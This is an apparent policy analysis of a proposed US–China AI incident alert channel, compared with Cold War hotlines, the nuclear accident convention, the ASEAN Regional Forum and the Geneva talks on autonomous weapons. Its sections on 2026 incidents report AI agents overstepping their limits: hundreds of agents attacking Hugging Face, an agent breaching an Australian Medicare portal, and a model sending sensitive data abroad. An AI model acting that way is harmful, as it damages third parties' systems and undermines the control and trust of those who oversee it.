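US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The two sides kept chip export controls out of it, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described two possible uses: warning the other side about a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, and telling it when an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack.

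The United States and China both announced within a week that they would establish a channel. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American announcement does not define "incident". VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* added that neither government had explained how the channel would operate or which agency would use it.

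A week later, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the two governments had agreed to have a line but not on when either of them must use it. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent called the line a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. The governments did not announce these details at the Shenzhen summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

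On the public record, then, a duty to notify remains an American proposal.

### Earlier channels and their records

Governments have been setting up such channels since the Cold War, with mixed results.

| Channel | What it asks of governments | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to the leader | Leaders used it in the wars of 1967 and 1973 |
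| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Keep ships clear of each other, avoid simulated attacks, give warning of dangerous activities and meet every year | Serious incidents became rarer |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Notify countries that an accident's radiation may affect | Japan reported on Fukushima in 2011, but no country admitted to a release in 2017 |
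| US–China crisis lines | Nothing that makes either side pick up | Calls went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and the defence line lay dormant in 2022 and 2023 |
| UN directory of cyber contact points, 2024 | Name diplomatic and technical contacts, voluntarily | More than 100 states have joined, but there is little public evidence of its use in a crisis |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. It carried text instead of speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested it every hour, so both governments knew it worked before they needed it. The 1963 agreement let the leaders decide what warranted a message, but a separate agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that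 might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement went further because it combined notices with rules of conduct. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships had harassed one another and sometimes collided. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It also required several days' warning of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft, and the two navies met each year to review what had gone wrong. Relations were improving when the agreement was signed in 1972, so it doesn't account for all of the fall in serious incidents. But the navies kept up most of their annual meetings even after relations worsened again. Naval officers on both sides had a practical reason to attend, since their own crews were at risk.

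The United States and China signed a looser version in 1998, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for meetings but set no rules of conduct. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in April 2001, Beijing did not answer American calls. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern: Beijing had also left calls unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The defence telephone line, which requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, went unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

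A government may leave a call unanswered to show displeasure. In 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A government that treats contact as a favour can withdraw it when the other side most wants it. Contact is harder to use as leverage if both governments think they would lose by cutting it off, and Elmgren and Koh see signs that Washington and Beijing are starting to think this about contact over AI accidents.

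The 1986 convention is the closest precedent for a duty to report accidents with a civilian technology, and both the United States and China are parties to it. After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later, during the Cold War and without first building much trust. This suggests that an accident that frightens many governments can lead to a duty to notify faster than years of dialogue can.

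The weakness of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is that the country where the accident happens judges whether the radiation is likely to matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, but its neighbours at least knew that there had been a release. By contrast, an AI agent that copies files from a foreign network may leave no trace that the victim notices and no evidence of which country it came from.

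### What triggers a notice

A channel's usefulness depends on its reporting threshold, and experts disagree about where to set it. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh would require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, and would exclude slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

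Triolo's trigger would cover more near misses but could overwhelm the officials who read the notices. If companies found 1,000 unauthorized intrusions a year, the receiving office would get nearly three notices a day, and staff might overlook a serious one. The stricter thresholds avoid this problem but could exclude a case in which an agent broke into a foreign database without doing visible damage.

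Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial incidents that officials have attributed to a state. This makes sense for a channel about shared risks, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. But the exclusion can be hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody may know whether an incident is an accident or an attack. If the trigger were based on effects, such as damage to a network in the other country, governments would not have to settle the cause first. The nuclear convention has a similar trigger, which depends on whether radiation may cross a border and not on who is to blame.

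Governments would also have to decide whether to report problems with the other side's models. Brown reported that Bessent has spoken of an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. In a case like that, an American company could know about a Chinese problem before Beijing did. If governments had to report only accidents with their own side's systems, Washington would not be required to warn Beijing.

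### Who must report at home

Companies usually learn of AI incidents before governments do, and a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo said that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. NIST's workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body that a particular event has happened, from continuous information sharing.

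Some incident-reporting rules already exist. California's Senate Bill 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and China requires rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. But the New York law does not take effect until January 2027. California normally allows 15 days, and it counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that broke into a foreign database might not qualify under that heading. Reports under both laws go to state offices, so someone would have to pass them on to a channel run from Washington.

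Elmgren and Koh concede that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but they would start on the channel anyway because waiting for those systems to improve could take too long. That is sensible as long as neither side assumes that a lack of reports means there have been no incidents.

### Who answers, and how quickly

The person who receives the notice must understand it and be able to reach someone with authority. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical agencies: the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests American companies' models, and China's foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. But so far Bessent and He have led the talks, and a finance ministry has no obvious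 expertise in AI systems that escape human control.

The person who answers should also hold a post that outlasts a change of government. The State Department envoy who helped lead the American side in Geneva in 2024 held a post that did not survive the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director in November 2026 after a series of technology outages. A channel that relied on the director alone would have lost its contact during the kind of trouble it was meant to handle.

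It also helps if governments use these channels regularly. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement. It would write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews might do the most good, because officials who have worked through a small accident together will know whom to call about a large one. The maritime agreement is still a risky model, because its talks were among those that China cancelled in 2022.

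If a company took the full 72 hours to tell its government, and the government then had to book a call 48 hours ahead, the warning would arrive five days after the company learned of the incident. A two-part notice would be faster because the sender could say within hours that one of its country's systems was probably responsible and that nobody had ordered the action, then supply the details as investigators confirmed them. Most messages could go between technical staff, but Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

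### What the sender may withhold and the receiver may do

A victim needs to know when the incident began, which networks it touched, whether it is continuing and how to stop it, but does not need the model itself. A government reporting an incident will be reluctant to explain exactly how its system got in, because the explanation could serve as instructions for an attack. Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to factual, technical information and keep intelligence and formal attribution out of the channel. Trump has said that the United States will not share its AI advances with China, VietNamNet reported. Even a short notice reveals something about what a country's models can do.

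The receiving government has to be free to protect itself, for instance by warning its hospitals. It is less clear whether it may publish the notice, use it in court or impose sanctions on the company responsible. This matters especially to Chinese companies. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six of them of malicious campaigns to copy the output of American models, according to The Straits Times. A company that expects its accident report to be used in a later accusation has a reason to keep the report vague.

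The nuclear convention lets governments use the information they receive without restriction unless the sender asks for confidentiality. Governments using an AI channel could also promise not to base sanctions on a notice, while leaving victims free to act on evidence they had found themselves. This promise would restrict the receiver only slightly, and it may be necessary for getting candid notices.

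Elmgren and Koh want the arrangement to be voluntary and free of enforceable commitments. That would suit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But a voluntary channel only lets governments exchange information. If a government may stay silent, the other side learns little from its silence and cannot accuse it of breaking a promise.

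### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show how much difference a reporting channel between governments could have made. The first is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

Both companies are American, so the case did not test relations between governments. If the victim had been a similar platform in China, Chinese officials would have known from 16 July that a large, coordinated attack had occurred, but not who was behind it. If the evidence pointed to American computers, they could reasonably have suspected an American intelligence operation. For the next four days, the US government could not have sent an accurate notice, because the company responsible did not yet know of its role in the attack.

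A channel could still have helped if it allowed questions as well as notices. Beijing could have asked on 16 July whether an American AI system might be involved, and Washington could have asked the leading companies to check their records. OpenAI might then have found the answer sooner. Once it had, an American official could have told Beijing the same day, before either government publicly committed to another explanation.

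The channel could not have stopped the attack, which had ended a week before OpenAI understood it. A message sent through the channel also could not have proved that the attack was an accident. Chinese officials would have had only an American assurance that nobody had ordered it, and a government that had ordered it would say the same. In August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an independent investigation. Such evidence would be more persuasive than the first message, but it took more than a month to appear.

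### The Australian Medicare case

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

How much of that delay a notification rule could have removed depends on when OpenAI discovered the access. If it discovered the access on 7 September, its notice on 10 September would have met a 72-hour deadline, and the other 81 days passed because it hadn't detected the access. If it knew by 1 August, the same deadline would have brought the notice forward 37 days, to 4 August, but Australia would still have waited 47 days.

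By 20 July at the latest, OpenAI knew that its agents could break into other organizations' systems, so it had good reason to search its records for earlier cases. The notice to Australia came 52 days later. A rule requiring companies to do such a search within, say, two weeks of a serious incident might have saved more time than a faster channel between governments.

Mistrust between governments can't explain the delay, because Australia is a close American ally and a company can write to the Australian government without a diplomatic channel. The same 84-day delay would have been more dangerous if the portal had been Chinese. If Chinese investigators had found the intrusion in July and heard nothing from Washington, they could easily have concluded that it was espionage. An agreed duty to notify would have made that conclusion more tempting, unless American companies also had a duty to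 look for such intrusions.

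## The ASEAN Regional Forum and its three-stage plan

The ASEAN Regional Forum has had a written plan for moving from confidence-building to prevention since 1995, and we can judge how the plan worked from three decades of meetings. For most of that time, the Forum dealt with territorial disputes and military build-ups, not AI. The United States and China have not published a plan for moving from an incident channel to a limit on AI.

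The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) founded the forum in 1994. *The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy* (Emmers and Tan, 2009) explains that ASEAN wanted to keep the United States engaged in the region and to draw China into habits of good international behaviour. Russia, Japan, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also take part, and Britain became the 28th participant in July (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2026).

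### The plan of 1995

ASEAN set out the plan in a concept paper, which the ASEAN Regional Forum (2024) reprinted in a collection for its thirtieth anniversary. The forum would develop in three stages:

1. Promotion of confidence-building measures
2. Development of preventive diplomacy
3. Development of ways to resolve conflicts

ASEAN reasoned that governments would not accept mechanisms they saw as "intrusive and/or autonomous" until they had a high degree of confidence in one another. But the paper set no timetable and gave no test for deciding when participants trusted each other enough to move to the next stage.

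The plan came with two lists of measures. Governments could start on the near-term list immediately, for example by publishing defence white papers or inviting observers to military exercises. The longer-term list was much bolder, and included advance notice of major military deployments, envoys to establish the facts of a dispute, a regional centre for reducing risks, an agreement on avoiding naval incidents, and an arrangement not to acquire or deploy ballistic missiles. The plan went well beyond diplomacy, since the missile arrangement would have explicitly limited the weapons governments could have.

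The plan for resolving conflicts lost much of its content in the year it appeared. China and other cautious participants insisted on replacing "conflict-resolution mechanisms" with "elaboration of approaches to conflicts", a phrase that *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015) dismisses as meaningless.

### Eight principles and a work plan

Participants then spent six years agreeing on what preventive diplomacy was. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia wanted practical tools such as early warning and fact-finding missions, according to Emmers and Tan. China, Myanmar and Vietnam wanted a definition first, and feared that outsiders would use the tools to interfere in their internal affairs. In Hanoi in 2001, the ASEAN Regional Forum (2001) adopted a definition and eight principles:

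1. Preventive diplomacy uses peaceful methods, such as negotiation and mediation.
2. It excludes military action and other coercion.
3. It should be timely, and works best early in a dispute.
4. It requires trust between the parties.
5. It proceeds by consultation and consensus among the forum's participants.
6. It is voluntary, and happens only at the request of all the parties directly involved.
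7. It applies to conflicts between states.
8. It respects international law, including non-interference in a state's internal affairs.

These principles conflict with each other. Suppose two participants' coastguards confront each other at a reef, and one government asks the forum for a fact-finding mission. If the other government considers the reef its territory and refuses, no mission can go, even if every other participant supports it. A mission would help most in the first days, but the forum must consult every participant before sending one. The principles also require trust, but the disputes that most need outside help are usually between governments that don't trust each other.

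Ten years later, the ASEAN Regional Forum (2011) adopted a work plan on preventive diplomacy in another attempt to move its discussions beyond confidence-building. But in a follow-up paper, the ASEAN Regional Forum (2013) conceded that the subject was still "a delicate issue" for some participants, and divided preventive diplomacy itself into three phases. Governments would begin with workshops and training that avoided uncomfortable subjects. They would then design tools suited to the region, and finally use those tools in real disputes, if invited.

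The examples in the 2013 paper were even more modest. The phase for real disputes was supposed to include mediation, but the paper's two examples for that phase were cooperation on problems such as trafficking and cybercrime, and encouraging the parties to a dispute to talk on the sidelines of forum meetings.

### What the forum carried out

The forum carried out much of the near-term list and little of the longer-term one.

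| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Statements of defence policy | The forum publishes a security outlook every year |
| Contacts between military colleges | Their heads held their 27th meeting in November 2025 |
| A mediating role for the chair | By 2009 the chair gathered information and dealt with other organizations; governments still disagreed about mediation |
| Fact-finding envoys and a risk reduction centre | Both were still under consideration in 2009, and neither is in the plan for 2026 to 2036 |
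| Advance notice of major deployments | In 2013 the forum encouraged voluntary notice of joint exercises |
| A regional arrangement against ballistic missiles | No agreement; in 2026 the forum was still expressing concern about North Korea's missiles |

The Hanoi text of 2001 described confidence-building as the forum's "main thrust". The plan of action that the ASEAN Regional Forum (2010) endorsed nine years later said it had been the "main focus". In the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026), foreign ministers agreed that it would continue to be the "main task". The Manila plan offers workshops, seminars, training and the sharing of good practice for preventive diplomacy. One of its sentences on the subject is nearly identical to one in the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Ha Noi Plan of Action II* (2020).

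The forum has stayed at information exchange on the five-level scale. Members may give notice of exercises, but they have no duty to do so.

### The ASEAN way of deciding

ASEAN makes decisions by *musyawarah* and *mufakat*, the Indonesian words for consultation and consensus. Under the 1995 concept paper, the forum's participants decide by consensus after careful and extensive consultation, and never vote. The forum is to move at "a pace comfortable to all participants".

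This differs from a formal veto because governments mostly raise their objections in private, before the meeting. A government with a formal veto can block a finished text in the meeting room, where everyone sees who did it. In the ASEAN way, whoever wants a new measure first asks the other governments what they cannot accept, then softens the proposal or leaves it for another year. These consultations usually settle any objections before ministers meet.

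The ASEAN way spares governments a public defeat, which makes them more willing to come back. But a reluctant government seldom has to defend its objection, and outsiders can't tell who weakened a text. Talks tend to end in agreements with little in them, rather than in the visible failures that a formal veto tends to produce.

Consensus can also be more flexible than a veto. The chair's statement of July 2026 expresses "grave concern" about North Korea's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, although North Korea is a participant, sent a representative to the meeting and probably disliked the wording. The chair issues the statement as an account of the discussion, and delegations do not sign it. The rule for changing the Manila plan is stricter, because all participants must consent, which amounts to a formal veto for each of them.

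### Why preventive diplomacy stalled

The most common explanation for the forum's difficulty in moving to preventive diplomacy is its size. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, six governments would all accept it about 74% of the time, but 28 would do so only about 24% of the time. Emmers and Tan reply that the European Union was heavily engaged in preventive diplomacy when they wrote, even though it had 27 members, as many as the forum had participants. They admit that the comparison is loose, since the forum's participants differ far more in their politics and views of security.

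Other analysts blame the stall on weak institutions. The 1995 paper ruled out a secretariat in the near future, and today a unit within the ASEAN Secretariat keeps the forum's records. In July 2026 ministers noted that many summary reports of past meetings were still unfinished, and asked the organizers to submit them by 1 December. A forum that has trouble finishing these reports isn't ready to run an early-warning centre. Still, governments that wanted such a centre could pay for one, so the weak institutions may be more a result of governments' reluctance than a cause of the stall.

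Attachment to non-interference may also explain why the forum has struggled to move to preventive diplomacy, though ASEAN governments and China have been more flexible outside the forum. In 2002 they signed a declaration renouncing the use of force over their rival claims in the South China Sea. ASEAN's chair also has a special envoy for Myanmar, whose internal conflict falls outside the forum's definition of preventive diplomacy.

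Emmers and Tan do not think rivalry between the great powers fully explains the stall either. They point to the Six Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, in which the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas managed some preventive diplomacy despite their conflicting interests.

Emmers and Tan conclude that none of these obstacles alone explains the forum's lack of progress, and add another. ASEAN's way of working was useful because it was informal, but the forum turned it into a fixed procedure. Consensus became a rule to obey rather than a way to find common ground. Unlike the Six Party Talks and the South China Sea dialogue, the forum could not adapt to the problem it faced.

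Later events partly support this account. The forum adopted a guide to its procedures in 2020, and in 2026 ministers told participants to keep following it. A proposal goes first to a specialist meeting, then to a group on confidence-building and preventive diplomacy, and then to senior officials. A government that dislikes a proposal therefore has several chances to delay it without rejecting it.

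But the comparison behind the account is weaker than it looks, because each of the other cases had only some of the forum's obstacles. The European Union is large, but its members are not military rivals. The Six Party Talks involved rivals, but only six governments and one problem. The South China Sea declaration touched on sovereignty, but it involved only 11 governments and one sea. The forum has all the obstacles at once, so together they could explain why it stalled, even if none could alone.

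The supposed successes also look weaker now. North Korea is still developing nuclear weapons. In July 2026, almost 24 years after the South China Sea declaration, the forum's ministers were still calling for its full implementation and hoping for a stronger code of conduct by the end of the year.

Rigid procedure may also have resulted from governments' reluctance, since those that never wanted fact-finding missions had good reason to insist on every step. The simplest explanation is that the governments most likely to be the subject of preventive diplomacy didn't want it, and the rules let them avoid it politely. Attitudes can change, though. Vietnam was among the reluctant governments in the 1990s, but VOV's *ASEAN Regional Forum adopts Manila Plan of Action for 2026–2036* (2026) reported that its foreign minister, Le Hoai Trung, urged the forum in 2026 to move away from "reactive dialogue".

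### The case for the forum

The forum's defenders can say that it was never likely to mediate between great powers but is still useful in other ways. It brings together governments that otherwise meet rarely or on bad terms. In March 1996, China held military exercises to intimidate Taiwan before an election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Emmers and Tan think the forum indirectly helped calm the crisis, because its meeting gave American and Chinese officials a place to talk.

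The week of ASEAN meetings around the forum has a similar use. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov held their first face-to-face talks in a year during that week in July 2026, according to Fulcrum's *ASEAN's Convening Power Meets Its Delivery Test*. These contacts are hard to credit to the forum's plan, since ministers could have met on the sidelines of any large gathering.

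Some preventive diplomacy may also go unrecorded. At a meeting of regional security experts in Brunei in 2007, a speaker described fact-finding missions and mediation in Asia as preventive diplomacy, and a senior participant from an ASEAN country took offence at the term. Emmers and Tan, who describe the incident, suggest that governments may prefer to do a little preventive diplomacy quietly while publicly maintaining their commitment to non-interference. If so, the forum's record is better than it looks from its documents, though others can't easily rely on a practice that governments won't admit to.

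The forum's practical work is the stronger defence, because better ferry safety, for example, saves lives whether or not the forum ever mediates in a dispute. Between November 2025 and July 2026 the forum held 18 meetings and training events. China and Cambodia ran a course on ferry safety, the United States and the Philippines ran one on chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, and officials met separately on disaster relief and maritime security.

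This work does less to improve relations between the two largest powers, the United States and China. Each helped run events that year, but they ran none of the 18 together.

### ASEAN texts on military AI

ASEAN governments made their main statement on military AI outside the forum, at the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting, which did not include the United States or China. The *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers on Cooperation in the Field* (2025), adopted in Penang on 26 February, warned that AI could cause an arms race or a miscalculation and make conflict more likely. The ministers committed to promoting responsible use, sharing lessons and training together.

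The ministers came closest to a restraint when they promised to ensure that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming a machine, but it doesn't prohibit any weapon. An armed force could deploy a drone that chooses its own targets and still comply by naming an officer who would answer for the drone's actions. The ministers also recognized a need for safeguards related to human judgement and control over the use of force, but they did so in the preamble rather than among their commitments. The statement therefore belongs at the level of information exchange.

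Six months later, defence institutes from nine ASEAN countries met in Thailand to advise the ministers. Their network, NADI, counts as unofficial, although many of the speakers were serving officers. NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records what each speaker proposed and what the group recommended. One Indonesian speaker wanted a binding document with limits on military operations that use AI, and a Malaysian speaker wanted binding regional policies in the long term. The joint recommendations call for a code to help ensure "ethical, transparent, and accountable" use and a centre to share information about AI threats, but they do not mention limits or binding force.

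Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar told the same meeting that non-interference and consensus help preserve unity and trust in ASEAN but can slow the adoption of strong security strategies based on AI. He urged governments to act before AI developments outpaced the region's preparations.

The forum has dealt with AI only briefly. In October 2025, ASEAN's foreign ministers adopted recommendations to revitalize it. At the time, analysts quoted in *ARF Must Evolve As It Enters Next Phase* (Wan Razali, 2025) were asking for measurable results instead of aspirational declarations. The forum's 2026 statement describes the recommendations as a way to make the forum more effective and relevant, and cites them as the basis for admitting Britain despite a freeze on new participants. The recommendations change how the forum works and are not known to commit any government to anything on AI.

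The forum met in Manila on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The chair's statement mentions AI once, among the challenges of a changing digital environment, and does not mention the attack.

The Manila plan, which the ministers adopted that day, goes a little further. China's foreign ministry published the full text on its website on 24 July. The plan covers general security for the next decade and includes some provisions on AI. Under disarmament, participants are to cooperate on military AI and, in relation to the UN talks in Geneva, on autonomous weapons. Under digital security, they are to share information and good practice on emerging threats, including AI. All of this is voluntary and subject to consensus.

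| Text | What it asks of governments on AI | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministers' statement, February 2025 | Promote responsible military use, share lessons and train together | Information exchange |
| Defence institutes' report, August 2025 | Nothing yet; it recommends a code and a centre for sharing information | None for governments; information exchange among experts |
| Recommendations to revitalize the forum, October 2025 | No known commitment | None known |
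| Chair's statement, July 2026 | Support new confidence-building work on digital security | Information exchange |
| Manila plan, July 2026 | Share information on AI threats and cooperate on military AI | Information exchange |

The Manila plan does allow for stronger measures. Participants are to adopt voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. A norm against using AI agents to attack hospitals, for example, would be a stated restraint. Participants are also to update and test a directory of digital security contacts every year, and officials could use it to ask about AI incidents as well.

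The ministers also promised actions that would be "specific, actionable and measurable", but the lines on AI contain no deadlines or targets. The first full review of the plan is due in 2031.

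## Consensus decisions and the autonomous weapons talks

The ASEAN Regional Forum's Manila plan refers its participants to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Those talks work by consensus, which gives each of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) a formal veto.

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. Governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. At a Review Conference in November 2026, most of them wanted to start treaty negotiations but failed to secure them.

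### Two models of a veto

Suppose each of the 128 parties independently has a 98% chance of accepting a proposed text. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.98^128, or about 7.5%. If each party's chance is 99%, the text has about a 28% chance, and it reaches 50% only if each party is about 99.5% likely to accept. Under majority voting, the text would be almost certain to pass in all three cases.

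Governments do not decide independently, since many follow their allies or their region. If the 128 parties acted as ten blocs, each with a 98% chance of accepting, the text would pass about 82% of the time. The chances of accepting also vary widely between governments. If 127 parties were certain to accept and one had a 10% chance, the text would have a 10% chance of passing, and adding another hundred willing governments would not change that. The views of the most reluctant party therefore matter more than the number of parties.

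In a different model, a reluctant party weakens the text itself. Possible texts lie on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and each party prefers whichever outcome is closer to its own ideal. A party whose ideal is 1 will accept nothing above 2, because anything higher is further from 1 than having no rule at all. If the median party's ideal is 6, a majority vote would produce a text at or near 6, but a consensus text cannot go above 2. The median party will accept 2 because it is better than no rule, so a unanimous decision can disappoint most of the governments that joined it.

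If the next most reluctant party has an ideal of 3, it would accept anything up to 6. The limit would then rise from 2 to 6 if only the most reluctant party changed its mind, but winning over any number of sympathetic governments would not raise it.

This model leaves out bargaining. A party whose ideal is 1 might accept a text at 3 in return for a trade concession, or to avoid the embarrassment of objecting alone. Diplomats can also write a text so vague that one government reads it as a 1 and another as a 6. Such a text postpones the disagreement, and the CCW talks have produced several.

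### From informal meetings to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts, which also works by consensus.

By 2021 the main disagreement was over whether an agreement should be legally binding. That December the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a non-binding code of conduct (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). Later that month the Review Conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (decision reproduced in United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organizations that campaigns for a treaty, said the mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world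 needed.

Two years later the parties asked the experts for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a document with no legal force, so governments that wanted a treaty could expect one even though the others had not committed to it. The Dutch diplomats who led the work called this mandate a "carefully crafted formula" in a briefing, the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

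The Dutch chair then revised a draft from session to session, and support for negotiations grew. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, 76 countries supported moving to negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that 70 of them were parties to the convention, about 55% of the membership. Years of technical talks had apparently persuaded many governments, but not those with the strongest objections.

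The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Le Poidevin, of Reuters, reported the same day that diplomats doubted the text would pass because of American and Russian opposition. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft before it passed, and removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

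The fullest account of what remained is in a Japanese newspaper report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements describe the weapons and exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, suitably limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and make it possible to switch the weapons off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

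These precautions are sensible, but the elements present them as ways of complying with humanitarian law, the existing law on how armed forces may fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the experts had not agreed on any prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but was not included in the final text. This outcome is close to what the model with the 0-to-10 scale predicts.

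### A conference without an agenda

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organizations, take part in the debate. This prevented the parties from adopting an agenda, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported. Six hours later the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution, and the talks moved behind closed doors.

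Russia said its grievance was with the EU, whose behaviour it called irresponsible, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia had raised similar objections before. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, an advocacy group that follows disarmament meetings, describes a 2024 meeting that went into informal session after Russia opposed civil society's participation.

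The parties did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure in 2026. The final document records both failures without naming the objectors, 日本時事新聞 reported. The parties also dropped the opening part of their declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working, whose existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties. A dispute over who could attend had therefore delayed work on weapons unrelated to AI.

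Closing the negotiations to the public also shut out several states that do not belong to the convention, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's coverage.

### The competing proposals

Governments came to Geneva with very different plans for the expert group. The table is based on the conference papers as 日本時事新聞 summarized them.

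| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal for a protocol | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| The decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

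A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention and binds only the states that join it. The other members of the group of seven were Belgium, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should deal with the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a website's summary of Guardian reporting, says 50 states including France, Germany and Italy had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October.

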